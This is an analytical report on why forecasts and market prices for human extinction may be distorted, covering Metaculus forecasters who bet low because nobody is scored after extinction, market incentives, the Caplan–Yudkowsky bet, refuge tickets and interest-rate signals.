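Good Judgment Inc, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the fault. It had raised the problem during the IARPA contests, but other participants voted against correcting it. On an extinction question, neither the fault nor the correction would matter to someone with a weight of zero, because multiplying zero by 26 still gives zero.

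Prizes for the top few places cause a different problem, since a forecaster who wants to win may do better by taking risks than by being accurate. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she forecast honestly, and 17.3% of the time when she distorted her forecasts on two questions. With about ten questions, distorting any one forecast gave a much smaller advantage. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. Neither adding questions nor using a lottery would help with a series of extinction questions, where the lowest forecast wins every time.

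Forecasters can also improve their average score by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose a site ranks people by how far their Brier scores beat the crowd's on average, and the crowd puts the probability of some event at 5%. By Sempere and Lawsen's calculation, someone who knew for certain that the answer was no would beat the crowd by only 0.00125, while good forecasters typically average more than 0.05. Answering would lower their average, so the best forecasters would have a reason to skip extinction questions. Ranking people by total score removes that reason, but anyone who answered for the extra points would earn the most by entering a probability of zero.

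## Betting low as a joke and as a strategy

Metaculus users noticed years ago that extinction would spare them the penalty for a low forecast, and some of them joke about it. It is much less clear how many lower their forecasts for this reason. Most of the evidence comes from a few comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

### Are the jokers joking?

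In the summer of 2020, a forum user asked how to interpret Metaculus' Ragnarök series, given that nobody would care about a Brier score after a catastrophe. Linch, then one of the most active forecasters on Metaculus, gave several reasons to be suspicious of the site's figures, including that people had joked about betting low on extinction questions because they wouldn't get a score if everyone was dead. Linch added, "at least, I hope they're joking".

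Another very active Metaculus user agreed with the rest of the list, but thought that several of the supposed jokers were serious. This user wrote that these people cared more about feeling "smart" for gaming the system than about the consequences of inaccurate forecasts. Neither user gave names or numbers.

The best-known version of the joke is a comment on jzima's question about extinction before 2100. Linch quoted it, without naming the commenter, on February 16, 2021, in the discussion below Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2021). The comment begins, "The optimal strategy on this question should be to assign the lowest possible probability." The commenter reasoned that if humanity survives, the forecaster gets as many points as possible, and if it doesn't, nobody will be interested in the result. They added a note calling this a "pseudo humorous comment", so it is unclear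 how seriously they meant it.

Linch warned that "nonzero predictors" take such comments quite seriously, or are flippant about these questions for other reasons, and told forum readers not to defer blindly to Metaculus. "Nonzero" here means "at least some", so the warning would be true whether it applied to one forecaster or several hundred. As a counterargument, Linch added that Metaculus makes its errors in public, while other sources may be making larger ones that nobody can see.

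In 2020, someone who took the joke literally would have entered 1%, the lowest forecast Metaculus accepted. If she believed the probability was 2%, she could only halve her forecast, whereas today's minimum of 0.1% would let her divide it by twenty.

The joke still affects how people read the site. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, Dickens (2025) says that on most questions he pretty much believes whatever the forecasters on Metaculus or Manifold predict. For existential risk he trusts his own estimates more, and he quotes Linch's remark about people betting low as one of his reasons.

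### Who would be around to collect?

A forum user named Pablo replied to Linch the next day that the supposedly optimal strategy was hardly worth following. He argued that it is virtually certain that by 2100 the forecaster will be dead, Metaculus won't exist, or the forecaster will no longer value the points. Even the slightest concern for accuracy should therefore outweigh the expected gain.

On March 25, another user, MichaelA, thought that "virtually certain" was a bit strong, and Pablo responded with an estimate:

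- Metaculus has a 6% chance of existing in 2100.
- The forecaster has a 1% chance of being alive, judging roughly from actuarial tables.
- If both are true, there is a 15% chance that she cares. She would have to remember the forecast, for one thing, and not be too senile to understand it.

Multiplying these gives 0.06 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.00009, which Pablo rounded to one in 10,000.

He says only that the 6% comes from "anthropic reasoning". He may have used a rule associated with the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, which assumes that we are observing a thing at a random point in its lifetime. Under this rule, something that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. Metaculus was just over five years old and needed to last another 79, which gives about 5/84, or 6%. Metaculus is now eleven, so the same rule gives 11/84, or 13%.

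Metaculus used "Metaculus points" as its main score until late 2023, when it replaced them with the Baseline and Peer scores. Anyone who bet low in early 2021 to collect as many points as possible was therefore maximizing a score that the site replaced less than three years later.

Linch objected to the 1%, saying that users had a somewhat better chance of being alive "because of the big correlated stuff" that people on the forum care about. This presumably refers to developments such as advanced AI, which might extend everyone's life at once and also change websites' chances of surviving. If so, multiplying the separate chances is a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future in which medicine gives today's forecasters a 50% chance of reaching 2100 and Metaculus has a 30% chance of surviving. If we keep Pablo's 15% for caring, that future alone contributes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.15,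 or about one in 440, which is 25 times his whole estimate.

### How much honesty is enough?

Whether a factor of 25 matters depends on how much the forecaster cares about being honest. The following model is original and very simple. Let *L* be the weight she puts on honesty, and *D* the weight she puts on points after allowing for the chance that she never gets to enjoy them. She believes *p* and reports *q*. Departing from her belief costs her L(q − p)². Under the Brier rule, a no costs her Dq², and she expects a no with probability 1 − p. A yes costs her nothing, because nobody scores it. She therefore wants to minimise

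L(q − p)² + D(1 − p)q²,

and the slope of this in *q* is zero when

q = Lp / (L + D(1 − p)).

| D/L | She believes 1% | She believes 5% | She believes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.91% | 4.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 2.6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.5% | 8.3% |

If Pablo's estimate is right, the top row applies to someone who would value points she actually received as much as honesty, and she has no reason to change her forecast. If the chance is one in 440 instead, she would report 4.99% when she believes 5%. Linch's objection seems correct, but it adds little to the case for betting low. At Pablo's odds, she would enter 2.6% only if she cared about points roughly ten thousand times as much as about honesty.

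The model assumes that she cares about honesty at least a little. If *L* is zero, her best report is zero however small *D* is, as it was for the forecaster who cared only about her score. The squared penalty is also very small for small lies. A person who would feel bad about any lie would report exactly 5% until the temptation outweighed that feeling.

### Why questions that close soon are more exposed

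Pablo conceded that the argument for betting low may have some force on shorter-term questions. The next table shows why, for someone whose real estimate is 5% and who values the points they collect as much as honesty. The chance that Metaculus survives comes from Gott's rule, and the other figures for 2100 come from Pablo. The remaining figures are guesses.

| Question resolves | Site survives | She is alive | She still cares | All three | Her best report |
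|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In three years | 79% | 99% | 80% | 62% | 3.1% |
| In ten years | 52% | 97% | 50% | 25% | 4.0% |
| In 2100 | 13% | 1% | 15% | 0.02% | 5.0% |

If she cared ten times as much about points as about honesty, she would enter 0.7% on the three-year question but still enter 5.0% on the 2100 question.

Forecasters' interest in points may fade faster than the table assumes. The leading forecaster whom Sempere and Lawsen quote on the antitrust question expected not to care about points that were about five years away. He was also clearly considering which answer would earn him points and when, so people sometimes make such calculations seriously as well as in jest.

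On most short-term extinction questions, though, forecasters have little room to bet lower than they believe. Few people think humanity has a 5% chance of disappearing within three years, and someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% is already at Metaculus' minimum. Forecasters who think extinction is both near and fairly likely have the most reason to bet low, and readers would most want to see their forecasts undistorted.

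### Reasons that don't depend on 2100

Pablo's estimate applies only to people who want the points. The user who doubted that people were joking had a different motive in mind, the satisfaction of outwitting the system, which a forecaster can enjoy as soon as she moves the slider. Pablo also imagined someone taking great pleasure in saying, 80 years later, that she had given humanity a 99% chance of surviving. She could do that even if Metaculus no longer existed, as long as she was still alive.

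According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site gives annual medals for comments, based on how many upvotes a user's comments receive. When Metaculus introduced medals, it awarded them retroactively in every category, back to the site's founding. A popular joke about betting low could therefore have helped its author towards a medal for the year he posted it, while the low bet earns nothing until the question resolves. Question writers can also get credit each year for the number of people who forecast on their questions.

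Many poor forecasts probably involve no strategy. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, by someone who had been forecasting on Metaculus since March 2020, lists getting people to spend time on important questions as one of three obstacles to making crowd forecasts useful. Linch reported in 2020 that a single forum comment, which he said wasn't very insightful by the forum's standards, had arguably changed the Metaculus community's estimates by about 10%. That looks more like carelessness than strategy, since people who were entering the minimum to collect points would have had no reason to change their forecasts after reading a new argument.

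Carelessness can push forecasts up as well as down, and a wish to sound the alarm can push them up. If a forecaster enters 90% on the 2100 question and humanity survives, the formula gives her −232 Baseline points. She is unlikely to receive that penalty, just as someone who bets low as a joke is unlikely to receive the reward, so she can use her forecast to warn readers.

Some forecasters enter very high numbers. On the Metaculus question about extinction five years after AGI, the mean was 13.2% and the median was 1.0%. If half of the forecasts are at or below 1%, the other half must average at least 25%. These high forecasts may be sincere. Dickens puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, though he calls his figures poorly thought out and only weakly endorses them. Nuño Sempere pointed out in reply to him that people more interested in existential risk are more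 likely to take part in these forecasts. That would raise the average even if everyone answered honestly.

### Does talking about it make it worse?

Pablo was unsure whether he should discuss the strategy. Readers ought to know that the forecasts might be biased, but the warning could give the idea to forecasters who hadn't thought of it. It could also persuade them that everyone else was already betting low, and so weaken the norm of forecasting honestly. He suggested treating the strategy as defection, at least on questions whose answers matter to society, and saying that people who use it should feel bad.

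Keeping quiet wouldn't achieve much, since the joke was already in the comments below the question, where any forecaster might read it. The worry about norms seems more serious. In the model, a forecaster who decides that honesty is foolish has a smaller *L*, so her best report falls even if she values points no more than before. Peer scores also give her a grievance, because each person who bets low slightly lowers the scores of those who don't. A warning that "many forecasters do this", which nobody has the evidence to say, could therefore cause some of the behaviour it describes.

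### What Metaculus does about it

Metaculus acknowledges that extinction biases forecasters' incentives on some questions, and it relies on their consciences to deal with the problem. In early 2024, readers of Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten* were discussing how people might bet play money on distant events, and one of them asked what anybody could offer him after an AI apocalypse that would be worth as much as $50 today. Someone replied on behalf of Metaculus that nobody bets on the site, where forecasters only receive scores and earn a track record and medals. For questions on which extinction biases the incentives, the reply added, "we encourage forecasters to predict their true beliefs."

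Metaculus is less careful in its general advice to users, which is that they will maximise their expected score on any question by predicting exactly what they believe. For an extinction question, this is true only if forecasters count the very bad score they would get if extinction happened, even though nobody would be alive to award it.

Metaculus applies the same medal rules to extinction questions as to other questions. For the two accuracy medals, it assigns each public question to the shortest period that contains the question's opening, scheduled closing and resolution, with a few days' grace for the closing date and 100 days for the resolution. Periods can last "1, 2, 5, 10…" years. jzima's question runs from 2017 to 2100, so it needs a period of at least 83 years. If the list continues through 20 and 50 to 100, the question could count towards a hundred-year medal, but nobody would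 win that medal this century. If the list stops earlier, the question can't count towards any accuracy medal.

Metaculus assigns each question to only one period to keep long-range questions together and reward people who are good at them. As a side effect, a low bet on the 2100 question can't improve anyone's ranking among short-range forecasters.

On a question that closes within a few years, the points could matter, because Metaculus gives accuracy medals to roughly the top 5% of forecasters and uses its leaderboards to select its Pro Forecasters. But a forecaster would have to bet low on many questions to make much difference to her ranking. The ranking for Peer accuracy divides her total by the number of questions she has covered, or by 30 if she has covered fewer. The 5 or so Peer points she could gain by entering 0.1% instead of 5% on one question would therefore raise her average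 by at most 0.17.

### How to count the people who bet low

Nobody appears to have published a count of forecasters who deliberately report low on extinction questions. The nearest thing is a count of zeros in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity in 2022. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers four sets of about 160 forecasts each and reports that between 3% and 6% of each set were exactly zero. Superforecasters made most of the zero forecasts.

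A forecaster who gives a probability of zero could be gaming the score, rounding down a tiny number, or reporting a real belief, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. One participant recalled a member of his group who said that extinction couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. Zero may have been an honest answer for that forecaster.

An experiment could separate the motives better. A platform would choose ordinary questions that resolve within a month and have about a 10% chance of a yes, then randomly divide its forecasters into two groups that answer the same questions. It would score the first group normally and tell the second that it will cancel their scores if the answer is yes. The second group would face the same missing score as on an extinction question, but soon and without a catastrophe. If they gave lower forecasts than the first, the cancelled scores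 would be the likely cause. Metaculus already expects people to exploit the reverse arrangement, in which a question can end only in yes or annulment.

The experiment needn't be large. Suppose 2% of the normal group enter the minimum, and cancelling scores leads one in ten of the others to switch to it. With about 100 people in each group, the platform would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one in twenty switched, it would need about 270 people in each group for the same chance.

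That would show how many people are willing to exploit a missing score, but they might be more scrupulous about human extinction than about next month's interest rates. The platform could ask everyone a second question, on whether humans will be extinct by 2040. It would tell a random half that their answers would be scored, and tell the other half that they wouldn't be, as Good Judgment Open told people who answered its question about climate change. People who enter the minimum because they believe it, or because they enjoy the joke, should be about equally common in both halves. If more people entered the minimum in the scored half, that would suggest that some were betting low for the points.

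Metaculus may already have some relevant data from when it lowered its minimum from 1% to 0.1%. It could check how many people who had forecast 1% on extinction questions moved straight to the new minimum, and whether this was less common on ordinary questions. That comparison would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because some of these people presumably already believed a lower number and had been waiting to enter it.

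In a new experiment, the instructions should state the scoring rule without mentioning what a forecaster could gain from it. That would address Pablo's fear of spreading the strategy and show how many people discover it themselves.

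## Prediction markets and bets when nobody could collect

A forecaster can enter 0.1% on Metaculus by moving a slider, but a trader who wants to lower the price of extinction on a prediction market has to buy "no" shares, which ties up her money until the market closes or she finds a buyer. The cost of tying up money can keep the price well above zero even if extinction is very unlikely.

### What a price on extinction measures

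Suppose people can trade on whether humanity will be extinct five years from now. A "yes" share pays $1 if humanity is extinct, but nobody would then be around to spend the dollar. A trader who cares only about what money can buy values that share at zero, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 50%.

A "no" share in a market on human extinction within five years pays $1 in every future in which the buyer could spend it. If a savings account pays 4% a year, 82 cents deposited today would also grow to $1 in five years, so 82 cents is the most she will pay for the share. Her estimate of the extinction risk doesn't affect this limit, because extinction would make the savings account worthless too.

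A yes share and a no share together cost $1, so a no price of 82 cents means a yes price of 18 cents. Sceptics can beat the savings account by buying "no" only when the yes price is above 18 cents, and their purchases then push it back down. If enthusiasts bid the yes price up to 15 cents, a no share costs 85 cents and returns 3.3% a year, so even someone certain that humanity will survive would earn more by leaving her money in the bank.

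The price can therefore be anywhere between zero and 18 cents, depending on how many people want yes shares for reasons other than the payout. These buyers may enjoy owning the shares, want to make a point, or hope to resell them once other people become more worried.

The range widens quickly with time. The table shows the highest yes price that sceptics would not bet against if they could earn 4% elsewhere. The last column assumes the platform pays 3.5% on the current value of their shares.

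| Years until the market closes | Platform pays no interest | Platform pays 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 18% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 32% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 62% | 11% |
| 73 | 94% | 30% |

Locked-up money is a problem for every slow market, and the two big real-money platforms now compensate traders for it. Kalshi started paying interest on cash and open positions in October 2024, at 4.05%, and was paying 3.50% by March 2026. Polymarket pays a "Holding Reward" of 4.00% a year, but only in eligible markets. Polymarket says the reward is meant to keep long-term prices accurate. It funds the reward from its own treasury and can change the rate at any time.

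Paying interest to traders should make prices more accurate on an ordinary question, as Polymarket intends. On an extinction question, it would lower the "yes" price without making it more accurate. If a platform paid the full 4%, buying "no" would be worthwhile at any price below a dollar, and sceptics could keep buying until the "yes" price was practically zero. This would happen even if every trader privately thought the risk was 10%, because nobody could collect on "yes" after an extinction.

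Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to list a market on human extinction. Kalshi told The New Republic in March 2026 that it doesn't allow markets directly tied to death (*Prediction Markets Are Eroding Our Civic Soul*). Traders had complained about how it settled a market on the removal of Iran's leader, who died in office. Polymarket has offered markets on nuclear detonations, but in 2026 it took one down within hours, after close to $1 million of trading, according to a 404 Media report quoted in *Everything is gambling now*.

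A common worry about disaster markets is that they pay people to cause disasters. An extinction market is an exception, because anyone who caused the extinction would die before collecting.

### Manifold's extinction markets

Manifold, where people bet mana instead of real money, has many markets on extinction. A user called jack created one on whether humans will be gone by 2030, borrowing the definition of a human from the Metaculus question about 2100. The rules cover how the market would resolve no but not how it would resolve yes. When Martin Randall asked about this, jack replied that the omission was "just for irony". The market should resolve yes if no humans are alive, but jack couldn't promise that anyone would be able to resolve it.

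Yes holders have one way to win. If everyone had become software by 2030, the answer under that definition would be yes, and the uploaded traders could collect their winnings if Manifold still existed.

Randall's own market is on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. At one point its price was higher than the price on jack's market, which covers extinction from any cause, including AI. The two prices therefore could not be consistent probabilities. One trader was not at all surprised, and blamed the misaligned incentives of extinction markets and the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a detailed story more likely than the broader event that includes it.

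These incentives remove the reason to make the trade that normally corrects such contradictions. If jack's yes shares cost 4 cents and Randall's cost 8, a no share in Randall's market costs 92. A trader could buy jack's yes and Randall's no for 96 cents and be owed at least $1 whatever happened. On an ordinary pair of questions, traders would do this until the prices were consistent. But jack's yes share pays only after extinction, so a trader who wants to spend her winnings would buy only the no share, leaving nothing to push jack's price up.

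Traders argue about the right level in the comments instead. One of them defended a figure of 14% by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts:

- a 50% chance of an early form of artificial general intelligence by the start of 2027;
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that;
- a 50% chance that the transition goes badly;
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would kill at least 95% of people;
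- a 40% chance that extinction would follow such a collapse.

The product is 3.6%, which the trader thought too low because each step makes the next more likely. Another user replied that the risk of catastrophe was in the low single figures and the risk of total extinction ten times smaller. Neither trader could expect the market to reward someone for correctly judging the risk to be high.

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, which compares forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus, found Randall's market at 5%. A market on nearly the same question by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone, was at 13%. Yudkowsky's market cancels itself in 2027 and returns everyone's play money, so until then people are trading on how the price will move. In Randall's market, nobody could collect on a correct bet that AI will kill everyone, which could explain its lower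 price. But people who share Yudkowsky's views may also be more likely to find his market, and we can't tell from two prices which explanation is right.

The same comparison found prices of 12% to 13% for extinction from AI by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150, and interpreted these as a sign that traders see little danger after 2060. I would be cautious about that reading, if only because a "no" share bought at 87 cents returns about 0.4% a year if it pays out in 2060 and 0.1% if it pays out in 2150, so traders have little reason to correct either price. In June 2026, a market created by James Dillard on extinction from AI before 2100 was at 14% with 814 traders, so a fairly large number of traders doesn't solve the problem.

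Market prices for extinction may stay too high because betting against them earns so little. In August 2025, 24 traders had put Manifold's *Will climate change wipe out humanity by 2100?* at 4%. Someone who thought that was far too high could have bought "no" for 96 cents and earned about 0.05% a year by holding it until 2100. Under the market's rules, if humanity is gone, whatever intelligent beings come after us would decide the outcome.

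Some of the strange prices are instead due to the small number of traders. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* also found a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, and only a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Survivors could collect on both markets, but each had fewer than 15 traders.

*The curve of AI death* concludes that extinction markets on Manifold behave more like opinion polls. A commenter below Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls", which seems about right, since users with more mana (Manifold's currency) can have more influence on the result.

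Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct...* pays only if people survive. In 2100 its creator plans to ask experts what probability people should have given, in 2023, to AI causing extinction or something worse before 2075. Seventeen traders had put the answer at 38%. Traders who bet on a high answer can collect, as can those who bet on a low one. But the experts will know that humanity survived, which is evidence that the risk was small, so their answer may be lower than the best estimate in 2023.

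### How extinction can move other prices

A trader who ignores futures without people may also misprice events that are not themselves catastrophes. Imagine a market on whether two rival governments will sign an arms treaty by the end of the year. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they will. She also sees a 10% chance of extinction before the market settles, which falls to 5% if they sign. These risks are unrealistically high for a single year, but they make the effect easy to see. Out of 1,000 possible futures she expects the following:

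| | Humanity survives | Humanity goes extinct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| No treaty | 330 | 70 | 400 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If she ignores the 100 futures in which nobody can collect, the treaty happens in 570 of the remaining 900, or 63.3%. In general, for an event E and extinction X, she pays up to

P(E | not X) = P(E)(1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X)).

Here the multiplier is 0.95/0.90, so her price is 5.6% higher than her probability. If an event made extinction more likely, her price for it would be lower than her probability.

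This works as long as the treaty is more common in futures where people survive, even if it doesn't prevent anything. The direction of the effect is therefore hard to predict for many events. A new safety law might be a sign that governments have been careful all along, or that something has frightened them.

A trader loses her payout to extinction only if it happens before the market settles. If a war begins in June, the market pays out in July and everyone dies in September, a trader who bet on war still has two months to spend her winnings.

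A less obvious weakness of the formula is that it treats extinction as if the platform refunded the bet. With a 10% chance of extinction, a trader who pays *p* for a yes share expects 0.57 from winning and 0.1*p* from refunds, so she breaks even when *p* = 0.57/0.9, or 63.3 cents. No platform will send refunds after extinction, but the assumption is harmless if she would otherwise have left the money in the bank, where extinction would also have made it worthless.

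But she might have spent the stake on a holiday. Then betting costs her something in all 1,000 futures and pays in only 570, so a yes share is worth 57 cents to her, less than her honest 60. By the same reasoning, a no share is worth 33 cents. She would buy "yes" below 57 cents, buy "no" when the yes price was above 67, and otherwise keep her money. Both the honest price and the formula's price lie between those limits, so she has no reason to move the market from one to the other.

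She could avoid this by borrowing the stake and repaying it after the market settles, since she would then pay only in futures where humanity survives. But at 8% interest for a year, the most she could offer for a yes share is 63.3/1.08, or 58.6 cents, so the interest would cost her more than the distortion.

With less extreme numbers, traders have hardly any distortion to exploit. Suppose the chance of extinction this year is 3%, and an event with a 9% chance would cut it to 0.2%. The formula raises the price from 9 cents to about 9.3. A trader would need very accurate estimates of both extinction probabilities for that difference to be worth acting on. The effect could become important if many people came to expect extinction before ordinary markets resolve, but it currently looks too small to detect in prices.

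Disasters with survivors can distort prices more directly, because the currency may lose its value. If a trader gives nuclear war a 5% chance and thinks a dollar would then be worth half as much to her, the payment-weight formula gives a price of 2.6 cents. Her location matters too. A trader in Australia might expect her government to keep working after a war in the northern hemisphere, but a US platform would still pay her in US dollars.

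Some questions that technically allow for survivors would leave few in practice. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a trader, apparently Yudkowsky, remarked that in most such cases AI kills everyone.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

Someone who expects the world to end can still profit from a bet if she gets her money first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

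Under the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. If either man dies, the bet passes to his heirs, though Yudkowsky's heir owes the money only if the inheritance exceeds $200. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses AI to end the world in a specific way. He would have been happy for the bet to cover every other cause too, because he couldn't collect after the world ended, whatever the cause.

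Let *p* be the chance that the world ends in the required way, and *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation. Ignoring other catastrophes, Yudkowsky repays with probability 1 − p. The two sides are worth the same when

100 = 200(1 − p) / (1 + r)¹³,

which gives p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 4% | 17% |
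| 5.5% | about 0% |

At a real interest rate of 2%, the bet favours Yudkowsky if the chance of catastrophe is above 35% and Caplan if it is below. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without the bet.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought it differed only in its publicity value. His point makes it harder to infer a belief from the bet. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would have owed about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and extinction would have cancelled that debt too. Even someone certain of extinction had no financial reason to prefer Caplan's terms to a cheaper loan.

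Yudkowsky wasn't trying to make money. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on a Go match and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky humorously decided to "exploit" Caplan's record by having him bet on the world's survival. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability, so we can't conclude that he put the chance of the world ending above 35%.

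Caplan's side of the bet is easier to interpret, but it gives only an upper limit on his estimate. If he discounted future money at 2% a year and was sure of being repaid, he must have put the chance of catastrophe below 35% to accept the bet. He called the worry fanciful, so his real estimate was presumably far lower. Commenters added that Yudkowsky might default, or that both men might forget. If Caplan saw a 10% chance of not being paid for such reasons, the upper limit falls to 28%. One commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's credit-worthiness would change along with the danger from AI, which would make the two risks hard to separate.

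A series of offers could narrow the range. Someone who lends $100 for 13 years and requires a 2% real return each year needs to get back at least $130.67 if she thinks the risk is 1%, and $129.49 if she thinks it is 0.1%. That $1.18 difference is smaller than the effect of raising her required return from 2% to 2.1%, which adds about $1.66. To tell which risk she believes in, we would therefore have to know her required return to within less than a tenth of a percentage point, as well as how far she trusts the borrower.

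An older bet may be slightly more informative. A commenter said that he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created superintelligent AI that didn't share human values and the world survived. Ignoring interest, the bet is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1%. He could think that because he expects such an AI to destroy the world, or because he doubts that anyone will build one during his lifetime.

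### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, looked for something that stays valuable until just before a catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets* he imagines a shelter in a mine, with years of food and power, permanently occupied by forty expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. The shelter opens every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket gives its owner one of the amateur places for a given period, and people can trade the tickets years in advance.

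Hanson pairs tickets to each refuge with tickets to an ordinary resort. Some tickets are valid only if a particular event has just happened, such as the US and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. The price of such a resort ticket rises with the chance of that event. The price of the matching refuge ticket rises with that chance too, and with the chance that the event will lead to a disaster in which the refuge helps.

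Suppose a week at either place is worth $1,000 as a holiday, a conditional resort ticket costs $20, and a conditional refuge ticket costs $120. The resort price suggests a 2% chance that relations break down. Buyers will pay an extra $100 for the refuge's protection, which they have a 2% chance of using, so the protection is worth $5,000 to them if they do use it. If they would pay $1 million to survive the disaster, the implied chance that the refuge saves them is 0.5%.

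That last step requires putting a value on living in a mine after everyone else has died, which no market supplies. Comparing prices may be more useful. If the extra price doubles while the $1 million stays the same, the danger has presumably doubled. Hanson would also sell places in refuges of different strengths, to measure how bad a disaster traders expect, and tickets conditional on particular policies, to see which ones would help. He admits that all this would need a subsidy because ticket sales wouldn't pay for it.

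Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that the tickets provide information only about disasters in which shelters work, people have time to reach them, and the guards still honour tickets. A commenter on Hanson's post expected those in power to confiscate the tickets as soon as the US and Russia were about to break off relations. The guards might also prefer to let in their own families.

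Confiscation would lower every ticket price, and could lower it most when the danger was greatest. Even with better enforcement, a catastrophe that kills everyone inside the refuge would make its tickets worthless, so a higher risk of such a catastrophe would lower their price. The tickets could give useful information about disasters that leave eighty people alive in a mine, but like a yes share on extinction, they pay nothing if everyone dies.

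### Reading the risk from interest rates

Loans let people who expect a catastrophe get money before it happens, and far more money is at stake in bond markets than in any forecasting market. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, whether the result was wealth or extinction. The title refers to artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.

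People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save for that date at all. In both cases they want to borrow more and lend less, which raises interest rates. In a simple version of the standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + growth + yearly risk of extinction,

if each point of expected growth adds one point to the rate. With 1% for impatience and 1.5% for growth, the rate is 2.5%. A 3% yearly risk of extinction, which would give humanity a 60% chance of dying out within thirty years, raises it to 5.5%. Growth of 10% a year with no extinction risk would raise it to 11%.

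Long-term real interest rates were low at the start of 2023, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from this that investors were not expecting AI to cause either extinction or explosive growth within about thirty years. Their argument doesn't require anyone to collect after extinction. A worried investor can borrow and spend the money now, or bet that rates will rise and take her profit when other investors start to worry.

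Interest rates, however, depend on much besides catastrophe. Hanson had already raised this objection to Yudkowsky's earlier idea of an "apocalypse bet" based on long-term loans, according to a comment below Fox's essay, and Yudkowsky later rejected the idea. Fox sees a similar problem with inferring people's beliefs from whether they save for retirement. A 20-year-old who expects the economy to end in 2040 has no reason to save, but most people who don't save are improvident, and someone who expects a utopia without money might not save either. High rates would therefore be hard to interpret, though low rates are some evidence against both extremes.

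It is also doubtful that worried people would borrow enough to move the interest rate. *The curve of AI death* cites from memory a remark by the economist Tyler Cowen that people who predict doom can't be sincere, because they ought to be taking on debt. It argues that heavy borrowing is a bad strategy even for someone who expects the end soon, and that it violates the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets to maximize the long-run growth of wealth. Someone who sees a 30% chance of extinction within ten years still sees a 70% chance of having to repay. Borrowing helps her only if she has something worth buying now, and many people who fear extinction would presumably rather keep some savings in case they are wrong.

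An investor who bets on higher interest rates does not need to spend, but she has to convince others of the danger before she runs out of money or time. If they realise it only in the last week, she does not profit until then. A small group of worried investors might lose money for years while everyone else sets the price.

These objections weaken the argument but don't defeat it. If most large investors expected extinction within a decade, they would be unlikely to keep lending for thirty years at 2%. For smaller risks, the signal nearly disappears. A 50% chance of extinction over the next 73 years, spread evenly, adds about 0.95 percentage points to the yearly interest rate. A 1% chance, the Metaculus forecast for the rest of the century, adds about 0.014 percentage points.

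## How the distortion reaches the published probabilities

Metaculus combines the entries of about 1,800 people into a single probability of 1% for extinction before 2100. Some of them may have entered a lower probability than they believe. How much these entries lower the published figure depends on how many there are and how the site combines them with the rest.

### What low entries do to a median

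In a hypothetical example made up for this report, a crowd's honest forecasts have a median of 3% and follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. The standard deviation is 1.5 on the log scale, so about two-thirds of the crowd believe the probability is between 0.7% and 13%. A randomly chosen 30% of the crowd then enter 0.1% instead of their honest forecasts.

Half of all entries must lie below the new median. The low entries supply 30 percentage points of that half, so the honest ones have to supply the other 20, out of the 70 that remain. That makes the new median the 29th percentile of the honest forecasts, which lies 0.566 standard deviations below their middle:

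3% × e^(−0.566 × 1.5) ≈ 1.3%.

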